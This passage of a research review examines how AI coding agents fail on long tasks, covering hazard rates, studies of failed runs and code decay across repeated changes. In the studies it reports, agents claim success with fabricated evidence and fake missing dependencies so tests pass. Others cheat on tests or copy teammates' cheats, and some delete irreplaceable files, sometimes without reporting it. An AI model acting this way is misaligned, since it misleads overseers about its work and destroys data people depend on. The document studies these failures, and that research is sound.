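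Ord gave up the constant hazard rate within two weeks. The Weibull curve has an extra parameter, κ, so it always fits at least as well, and a better fit alone would not have persuaded him. But κ was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents do better than he had thought on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. He also noted that in Hamilton's fits the Weibull curve put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic curve's estimate, and he called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". This is a large gap in knowledge about agents, because much useful work needs 99% reliability.

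Hamilton saw the low κ as good news, taking it to mean that agents "don't accumulate errors and get worse". If so, someone supervising a coding agent could relax once the run was well under way, but if the hazard rises instead, outer loops with short runs and frequent restarts make more sense. Hamilton's reading depends on whether the fitted curve describes what happens inside a task at all.

### Why the curve cannot settle it

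METR's data don't include the same task at different lengths. The success rates for short and long tasks come from different sets of tasks, so the shape of the curve reflects differences between those tasks as well as what happens during a run.

Suppose an agent meets equal numbers of hard and easy tasks at every length, and its hazard is constant on each kind, with a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and ten hours on easy ones. Its measured horizon is 2.6 hours, because at that length it completes 16% of the hard tasks and 84% of the easy ones, an average of 50%. At 5.2 hours it completes 3% of the hard tasks and 70% of the easy ones, an average of 36%. Although the hazard on each kind is constant, a Weibull curve fitted through those two averages would have a κ of about 0.55, and someone might conclude from it that the hazard declines. The κ is this low because the agent fails almost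 all the hard tasks at 5.2 hours, so nearly all its remaining successes are on easy ones.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved that any logistic curve of METR's type with β at or below 1 is exactly what some mixture of constant-hazard tasks would produce. The same curve can also come from tasks on which the hazard rises throughout. Zhao let difficulty vary between tasks but gave them all the same shape *k*, which works like κ within a single task. Any *k* from β upwards can then produce the measured slope, so a curve with β = 0.8 is compatible with hazards that fall slightly, stay level or climb steeply. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, the Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, lower than Hamilton's values for the leading models.

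### What repeated runs add

METR ran most agents on the same task more than once, and Zhao shows how to use these repeated runs. If an agent faces a total risk *R* on a task, one run succeeds with probability e^(−*R*). Two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2*R*), the same as one run facing twice the risk. If the hazard is constant, doubling the task's length doubles the risk, so the chance that two runs both succeed at length *t* should equal the chance that one run succeeds at 2*t*, even after averaging over easy and hard tasks.

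It holds in the example above, where two runs at 2.6 hours both succeed on 3% of the hard tasks and 70% of the easy ones, or 36% overall, the same as one run at 5.2 hours. Suppose instead that the single-run curve were the same but both runs succeeded 42% of the time at 2.6 hours. One run succeeds that often at 3.8 hours. The risk would then double with only a 46% increase in length, so it would be growing faster than the length. In general, the two lengths differ by a factor of 2^(1/*k*), and 1/*k* below 1 points to a rising hazard.

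Zhao applied this to both of METR's public data releases and found no model for which the 95% interval for 1/*k* lay entirely above 1. The repeated runs therefore give no evidence of the decline that Hamilton and Ord inferred, though they don't rule one out. For the five strongest models in the older release, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, every interval lay below 1, with estimates from 0.24 to 0.43. At those values, a model was as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a task as in a single run of a task only 18% to 35% longer.

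Those five results come from pairs of runs that METR started at different times. Runs started together might share a problem such as a server fault, which would make their outcomes agree more often, and that extra agreement would look like a rising hazard.

The evidence from the newer release is less clear. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of ten leading models had intervals below 1. Only five had enough data when the runs had to come from separate batches, and three of those had intervals below 1. When Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times, none of the ten had an interval below 1. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also changed. The median of 1/*k* over all the models with enough data was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for those with measured times and 0.98 for those with estimated times. Zhao could not identify the reason.

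All this assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that the single-run curve has METR's logistic form. Using *k* to describe how a run unfolds also requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a four-hour task, which horizon data cannot test. Without that assumption, a high *k* may only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time does, or that human time is an imprecise measure of difficulty. The controlled experiments in the previous section are a better test of what happens during a run because they used the same task at several lengths, though their results depended on whether the model reasoned before replying.

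Without relying on these assumptions, Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs on a given task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If METR's curve gave the right probability for each task and the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. So at its 50% horizon, an agent tends to complete about half the tasks reliably and fail the rest reliably, and seldom has an even chance on any one task. This makes retrying less useful, as the theory section explained, but it helps a team that can learn which tasks the agent completes. Zhao also cites an analysis in which the horizon for four successful runs in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

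### Uncertainty in the horizons themselves

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let the relation between time and difficulty bend, and found it close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for the agents. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's model also predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than the baseline did, on all twelve scores.

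The flat stretch mainly affects older models, whose horizons fell inside it. But the tasks Nguyen and Fithian analysed took only up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the straight line should continue for longer tasks. If the line flattens again at a week or a month, horizons could jump with little change in ability, and if it steepens, horizons could stall while models keep improving.

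The 80% horizon is even less reliable. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a model in which tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty. Under this model, the task length at which an agent completes a typical task 80% of the time differs about tenfold from the length at which 80% of all its runs on tasks of that length succeed. Moss also fitted four plausible trends to the horizons. All four fitted equally well and gave similar values for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

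Choices in the analysis also change the measured horizons. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Zhao's fits put the same model, GPT-5, at 121 minutes on the older release and 241 minutes on the newer one, for which METR had changed the tasks and the software that runs them.

The human times are another source of error, because METR's method treats them as exact. In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to include their uncertainty, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of the average, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would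 put a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At one doubling every 3.6 months, even the factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with task length. This could plausibly have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data. The growth rate on tasks of this kind is therefore much better established than any single horizon.

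### From timed tasks to maintained software

A METR task begins after someone has written the instructions and the scoring program, and it ends when that program has run. On a working project, much of the labour comes before this stage, as Hopper and Brooks both stressed, and more comes after it. Because scoring is automatic, the check is also set in advance. An agent that passes it by duplicating an existing function gets full marks, because nobody will have to maintain the result.

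Human time is also a rougher guide on such projects. A change that takes a program's longtime maintainer an hour may take a newcomer two days, so the task's measured length depends on who does it. Outside software, human time can predict success only weakly. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found this on tasks about understanding videos, and that another group found it across a broad range of economically relevant work.

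In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, did the tasks to the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to infer the METR-style horizons from models' scores on Epoch's index, and Moss found that 80% horizons could be off by a factor of ten. If the METR-style horizons were too long by that much, the error would explain much of the gap but still leave a factor of three or four.

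Time horizons are good evidence that agents can complete much longer programming tasks than they could a year ago, provided the tasks are well specified and automatically checked. They apply to maintained software to the extent that people can divide the work into such tasks, and the human times used to measure task length don't include the time spent dividing it. METR's trials, in which developers worked on projects they already knew, come closer to measuring the work that horizons leave out.

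## Studies of failed runs: where errors enter and why they persist

A time horizon is calculated from whether runs succeed or fail, so it doesn't show what went wrong in a failed run. To find that out, researchers read trajectories, the full records of what the model wrote, what the harness ran and what came back. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied runs of seven models in three harnesses on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Of the 1,794 runs they analysed, 1,184 failed.

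One study marked three steps in each failed run: the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure; lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course; and the first visible sign that something was wrong. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16.

Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step, which leaves less room for a repair than the difference of about five steps between these medians suggests. In 39% of the failures there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

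The labels are judgements made in hindsight. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted them, and two people then read each failed run and decided the final labels. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), though starting from the same draft may have raised their agreement.

The study is a better guide to how errors spread than to how often current agents fail. Its models date mostly from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The 21 combinations of model and harness passed between 19% and 45% of their tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has since passed 81.8% of single attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, according to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

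### A command that printed nothing

In one of the failed runs, GPT-5 had to build a website in a Git repository. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository's `.git` folder and `cd` to the folder containing it. The search probably found nothing, in which case the command would `cd` to the current folder and succeed without an error. The command printed nothing, which is normal when `cd` works, and the agent carried on as if it had moved. It was still in `/app`, where it had started.

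At step 6 the agent ran two commands to set up a Git branch and began building the site. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in here, because the agent never went back to check which folder it was in. From step 7 to step 22 it wrote every page of the site in the wrong place, and no command returned an error. At step 23 it ran `git add -A` to prepare the files for a commit, and Git replied that this was not a repository. That was the first visible sign, 21 steps after the mistake and 17 after lock-in. (Git normally prints the same error for branch commands, so the published trace of step 6 may be abridged.)

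One extra command to print the current folder after step 2 would have exposed the mistake. Even at step 23, the agent might have found the repository and copied the finished pages into it. Lock-in describes what agents did, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that recovery was impossible.

### Misused information

In 57.9% of the failed runs, the agent already had access to the information needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it. Another 32.8% failed because the agent lacked knowledge or skill, and 9.4% mostly because of obstacles in the environment. The most common single cause was a false assumption that the agent acted on without checking (30.7%), followed by missing knowledge (24.0%) and neglect of a requirement stated in the task (14.9%).

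In one example of a false premise, an agent using a Gemini model had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. It tried to use `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, but the shell returned `sudo: not found` because the program wasn't installed. In its next message, the agent treated this error as a lack of permission, although it appears to have been running as the administrator already. It eventually created the folder in its home directory, which was the wrong location, and set and verified the correct access rules there.

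An annotator could also call this a knowledge gap, since a system administrator would know what the message meant. The exact split between causes depends on how people classify such cases, but misused information was the largest category for all 21 combinations, with shares from 44% to 80%.

An earlier study of issue fixing, *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with this. It compared three agents' patches with the accepted fixes on SWE-bench. In 72% to 81% of failed runs, the agents edited the right files but made the wrong changes.

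### What agents do with warnings

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, so making a mistake doesn't by itself distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Recovery took a median of 5 steps, whereas failed attempts at recovery took 12. This suggests that the chance of repair, which the theory section treated as constant, falls as the attempt gets longer.

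Warnings such as error messages appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). But the agent acted on at least one warning in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before lock-in. Timing may explain part of this gap. The agent had until the end of a successful run to respond, while in a failed run only a response before lock-in counted, and the first visible sign of a problem often came after that point. The comparison doesn't show how many failed runs would have succeeded if the agent had responded sooner.

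After lock-in, few agents stopped quickly:

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Stopping soon afterwards | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

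The 24% of agents that repaired the wrong problem wasted the most steps. Each repair could look sensible, but it followed from a wrong diagnosis that the agent never revisited. This helps explain why Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were consistently longer than successful ones. But length doesn't necessarily cause failure. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 trajectories in which the link between length and failure reversed once the researchers controlled for task difficulty.

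Fabricated success was more common than the table suggests, because it also occurred alongside other activities. In 26% of all failed runs, the agent gave false evidence for the results or completion it reported. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it was mostly a response to failure rather than its cause. Someone who reads only the agent's final message is therefore most likely to be misled when the run has failed.

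Agents that work together also fail to act on evidence of their errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it. In other runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued. For example, one agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

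Agents sometimes responded to trouble, most often by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the original error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the agents returned to the same loop. Restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restart would have repeated it.

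This evidence is weaker than that from the terminal study. Claude did all the annotation, and there is no figure for how often human annotators agreed with it on the same questions. In 88 runs where people had earlier marked a decisive step, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of it 59% of the time. Most of the tasks involved answering questions, often by searching the web, rather than working in a codebase with tests. The sample also contains only failed runs. If a response had fully corrected the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample, so it's unsurprising that no response worked.

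### Errors that come in clusters

Rahman and colleagues measured how one wrong step affects the next, using 2,518 trajectories from software engineering, terminal work and biology. On SWE-bench, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. On Terminal-Bench, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

The SWE-bench rates imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run. If errors were independent, as the basic *p*ⁿ model assumes, only 25% of 28-step runs (the average length) would have no wrong steps. Because errors cluster, the figure is about 42%, and the runs that do go wrong tend to contain repeated errors.

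Some of this clustering must come from hard tasks, which produce many wrong steps whether or not one causes another. The adding experiments by Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of task difficulty from the effect of earlier errors, but studies of recorded runs can't.

An error's consequences also depended on the environment. On SWE-bench, agents missed their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or error message exposed the problem. On Terminal-Bench, agents usually acknowledged their mistakes but solved only 19% of those tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer feedback that software projects provide. They call these comparisons directional because the samples were small.

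Rahman and colleagues also found that about 43% of failures had no single turning point but built up over several weak decisions. Zhao and colleagues marked a decisive error in every failed run. If a similar share of their failures were gradual, some of the steps they marked only approximate a turning point, and the median, step 7, is less precise than it looks.

### Whether finding the error helps

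*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) tested whether correcting one mistake is enough to rescue a failed attempt at a repository task. In a random sample of 30 runs, annotators corrected the step they had marked as the earliest decisive error, left everything before it unchanged and let the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded. However, people wrote the corrections, and the runs came from a set in which each had failed exactly one test, so many may already have been close to success.

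Finding the right step automatically is much harder. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to name the first mistake in each failed run. The best model was exactly right on 26.8% of the SWE-bench runs, and the best on Terminal-Bench was right on 32.3%.

TrajAudit, the diagnostic tool that gives its paper its name, imitates the way a programmer debugs:

1. A model reads the failing test and its error output, and guesses which phase of the work went wrong.
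2. Ordinary software hides most of the tool results in the trajectory, keeping those that contain code changes or words such as "fail" and "exception".
3. An investigating agent reads what is left, asks for hidden results when it needs them, and names a step.

TrajAudit found the exact step of the error in 52.0% of 102 failed runs, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods. Depending on the model it used, its accuracy was 54% to 57% for errors near the middle of a run, but only 19% to 26% for errors in the first fifth. When it was wrong, it chose too late a step 81% of the time, and its misses were 14.5 steps late on average. An early misunderstanding is hard to locate because all the later work follows from it, and the record contains no change from sound work to unsound. In the terminal study, the typical decisive error came about a quarter of the way through a run, close to the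 part where TrajAudit does worst.

TrajAudit also needs the test results, so it works only after a run has failed. To see whether a model could detect failures during a run, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of various trajectories and asked whether the run had passed lock-in. Its warnings were 82% correct, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when given the task's core requirements. Among runs where the agent had neglected a requirement, the share it caught rose from 3% to 22%. With or without the requirements, it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in. A monitor can't recognise a departure from a specification it hasn't been given, so a written specification is as useful to the monitor as to the agent.

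The clearest gain so far comes from comparing finished attempts. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small 4-billion-parameter model, on labelled trajectories, then had it choose the best of several runs at each task. This raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%. On SWE-bench Verified it reached 78.0%, compared with 75.6% for Opus 4.6 and 76.8% for another agent working alone. Each choice requires paying for several complete runs, and the result doesn't show that interrupting an agent in the middle of a run would work as well.

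### Passing the check without doing the task

In all the failures described so far, the agent's work didn't pass the final check. An agent can also pass a task's checks while violating the task's intent, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as reward hacking. A coding agent can read the tests and write code just to pass them, unlike GenProg, whose overfitted patches came from a blind search.

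*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents whose job was to get existing software running. When a component the software needed was missing, some agents created a stand-in. The tests then passed even though the real component was still missing. Telling the agents not to replace missing components made this less common but did not stop it.

Passing the tests also doesn't show what else the agent did. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible, in the runs they studied, and some occurred in runs scored as solved. In one such run, the disk filled up while the agent was building a project, so the agent cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

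Recent models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The safety company Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

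A low rate of cheating in these scenarios may not carry over to a particular company's projects. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted several kinds of loophole in text-based games and found that a model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another. Cheating is also difficult to count because, as Efroni notes, both human inspectors and language-model judges can be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes whose use software can detect. The British government's AI Security Institute uses a model to look for cheating in its own tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because that model may miss some cases.

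Instructions and teammates' work also affect whether agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Of the agents shown a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

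Labelling a cheat as rejected gave little protection, since most agents copied it anyway. Agents also cheated on new problems. On a new task with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Many outer loops likewise give each new run the files and notes from earlier runs. If agents in these loops behave like Vaid's, whoever catches a cheat should also remove it from the repository so that the next run doesn't read it.

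## Benchmarks of repeated change: what happens to the code

On a real project, each change starts from the code the last one left. Faults can therefore build up in the program across runs as well as within one, even if every run passes its tests. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark of long-term maintenance, cites estimates that maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of the lifetime cost of software.

Suppose an online shop gives its members 10% off, and an agent adds this line to the checkout code:

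```
total = price * 0.9 if member else price
```

The next request is to show the total on emailed receipts. The agent copies the line into the receipt code, and all the tests pass. Then the shop raises the discount to 15% on orders over $100. In a new run, the agent changes the line in the checkout code but misses the copy. The new test covers only the checkout, and the old receipt test uses a $50 order, so every test still passes. A member who buys $200 of goods now pays $170 and gets a receipt for $180.

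The second run could have moved the discount rule into one function for both parts of the program to call. Refactoring like this, which reorganises code without changing what it does, would have taken a little longer but made the next change a single edit.

### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of decline using 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and the files it left at the previous one, but none of the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent has to choose an internal design and then build on it. The agent never sees the tests.

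In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version only has to search Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns that match the structure of code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

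The benchmark has two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is the number of independent paths through a function, or roughly its number of branches plus one. Each function *f* has a mass of

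mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √(lines of code in *f*)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. A program with one function of 100 lines and a CC of 17, and two functions each with 25 lines and a CC of 3, has masses of 170, 15 and 15, so its erosion is 170/200, or 0.85. Splitting the large function into four, each with 25 lines and a CC of 5, reduces erosion to zero, although the program still has the same number of branches. A low score can therefore mean a clearer program or just more, smaller functions.

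Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, including these seven:

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
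| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The strict score counts a checkpoint only if the program passes all of that checkpoint's tests and all the earlier ones. The isolated score ignores the earlier tests, and the core score covers only the main functions in the specification. No model got through every checkpoint of any problem. Under the strict score, one unrepaired mistake at the second checkpoint makes every later checkpoint count as a failure. But even the best isolated score was only 28.1%, so the new work often failed its own tests too.

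Erosion rose in 77% of the attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the first and the last. In a problem called `forge`, Claude Opus 4.7 began by using a standard Python library to read the program's command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint it had replaced the library with its own code, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, one for a form such as `--config x` and one for a form such as `--config=x`. The main function had grown from 38 lines to 240, and its CC from 13 to 92. As with the copied discount, anyone changing how options work would now have to make the same edit in fourteen places.

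### Human code also decays

Programmers have long known that software tends to get messier as people change it. To see whether agents are worse, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects at up to 30 points in each project's history. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. Popular projects scored about the same as hobby projects. Only 18 of the 473 were more verbose than the average agent program.

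Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects, so decay isn't unique to agents' code. It rose about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' code as per sampled commit in the human code, but these steps aren't equivalent. A checkpoint adds a whole feature to a program that began empty, while two sampled commits may be months apart in a mature project. The human sample also consists of maintained projects, so it leaves out those that people abandoned because the code had become unmanageable. The agents' instructions were to satisfy the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do," so the agents had no reason to tidy up.

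### Messy code or wrong code

Erosion matters mainly if it makes later changes fail or cost more. In SlopCodeBench, erosion had almost no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.02) and a weak one with its cost (0.17). Program length correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50).

However, agents do much worse when they build on their own code than on other people's. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the history of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development. The score combines the new tests an agent makes pass with the old ones it avoids breaking. Agents scored over 80% when every milestone started from the developers' code, but at most 38% when they had to build on their own earlier work. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Agents kept adding new features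 at a nearly steady rate, but the features they had broken accumulated.

The agents' code might have been hard to build on because it was badly organised, or simply because it was wrong. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these explanations. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, they ran the same agent on the same task twice, once from the developers' earlier code and once from the agent's own. Starting from its own code lowered an agent's success on the new task by 5.6 percentage points on average. The next table gives the share of runs that ended with the new tests and all earlier tests passing:

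| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs of runs | From the developers' code | From the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

When the agent's earlier work was correct, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code, but later runs almost never repaired earlier mistakes. Part of the 1.9% is due to the definition, since an inherited failure counts against the run until someone fixes it. But agents also solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often when they started from faulty work. In one case, Claude Code running a DeepSeek model handled line breaks wrongly in its first change and reused the faulty logic in its second. It had completed the second change correctly when starting from the developers' code.

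This suggests that wrong code is the main problem, at least over short sequences. The typical project had only 1,744 lines and the typical change was 17 lines, so poor organisation had little chance to do harm. The comparison also misses any fault that no test covers, such as the incorrect receipt. Pan and colleagues advise agents to make sure all earlier tests pass before finishing a change, but the agents in their experiment couldn't have done this because those tests were hidden. Agents on a real project can follow the advice only if somebody has written good tests.

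### Telling the agent to refactor

Orlanski and colleagues tried to keep the code clean with a prompt that warned the agent against huge functions, heavy nesting and needless checks. With GPT 5.5, the prompt cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2% and the cost rose by about a tenth. A second prompt, which required a plan before any code, had smaller benefits and a similar drawback. The code started out cleaner but usually got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Only GPT 5.4, with the first prompt, ended with better code than it started with.

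Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, gave agents more specific feedback. After each turn that changed code, their harness listed the changed functions with a CC above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. A control group received general advice on clean code at the same points, but no measurements. On SlopCodeBench, the four models in the control group finished with erosion between 0.05 (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 0.70 (GPT-6 Luna). With the measurements, all four finished with erosion close to zero.

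Much of that drop came from splitting large functions into smaller ones, as in the example with the four functions. When Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained for three of the four models. But these three models' programs had at least 14% fewer branches, so some of the simplification was real.

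The simpler programs were no more correct than the control group's. The share of hidden tests passed differed by 0.3 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to +1.8). Chapados and colleagues suggest that the programs were too small to benefit from good structure. They also note that many failures come from misreading the specification, which refactoring can't fix.

Refactoring can itself break code. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) describes agents that refactored code while consulting a code-health score. In all but one of the session logs examined, the agent finished without compiling or running the result. The benefit may also vary between codebases, since *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) found that a prompt's effect on a program's structure depended on the program's existing architecture.

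### Larger changes and changing requests

Real requests are often much bigger than a single bug fix. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the release notes for the next version of an established Python project and asked them to make all the changes at once. The 48 tasks required edits to an average of 21 files each. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of them, compared with 72.8% of the single issues in SWE-bench Verified. About 64% of the tasks were not solved by any combination of model and harness. These tasks drew on an average of 14.8 pull requests (proposed sets of changes), compared with 1.7 for the easiest group.

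Le and colleagues give 25% as the best result on SWE-EVO, for GPT-5.4, but their table shows GLM-4.7 solving 39.6% of tasks in the SWE-agent harness. The same model solved only 4.2% in another harness, OpenHands, so the ranking is unreliable. Every task also starts from the developers' code, so SWE-EVO tests how agents handle large changes, not how they work with code they wrote earlier.

Requirements also tend to emerge bit by bit. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) took 75 fully specified tasks and had a second language model play the user. This simulated user opened with a vague request, inspected the agent's files, and added corrections and requirements over several messages. They modelled it on senior developers in recorded sessions, who tend to write short messages and care about exact details. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when given the full specification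 at the start and 26.7% when it worked with the simulated user. GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

GPT 5.5 labelled the reasons for failure in 287 failed runs. Forgotten requirements and technical bugs were the most common, each accounting for about a third of the labels. Like the instructions that compaction drops, a forgotten requirement leaves no trace in the code, so the next run can't recover it from there. About 12% of the labels were for requirements the simulated user had never mentioned, which is a flaw in the benchmark. The simulated user's demanding style explains only a little of the drop. With a plainer simulated user that gave out the requirements more readily, both leading models still solved only 29.3%.

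### Later models

Newer models don't consistently write cleaner code. In SlopCodeBench, average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. In late 2026, Chapados and colleagues tested still newer models, though not their developers' strongest. With only general advice on clean code, these models passed 67% to 78% of the hidden tests at the final checkpoint. Those figures can't be compared with the strict score, which gives no credit for a program that fails even one test. The models fully solved 19% to 31% of a set of 35 SWE-EVO tasks, within the range of the earlier results.

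Better models could still remove much of the penalty for building on an agent's own code. Pan and colleagues found that the penalty came mostly from earlier mistakes, and a model that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer in the code for the next run. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so we don't know how much they would reduce the penalty. The studies also don't show what happens to a program over many years of changes. The longest sequences have 8 checkpoints in SlopCodeBench and 23 milestones in SWE-Milestone, whereas a commercial program may go through thousands of changes.

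## Trials and repository studies: developers working with agents

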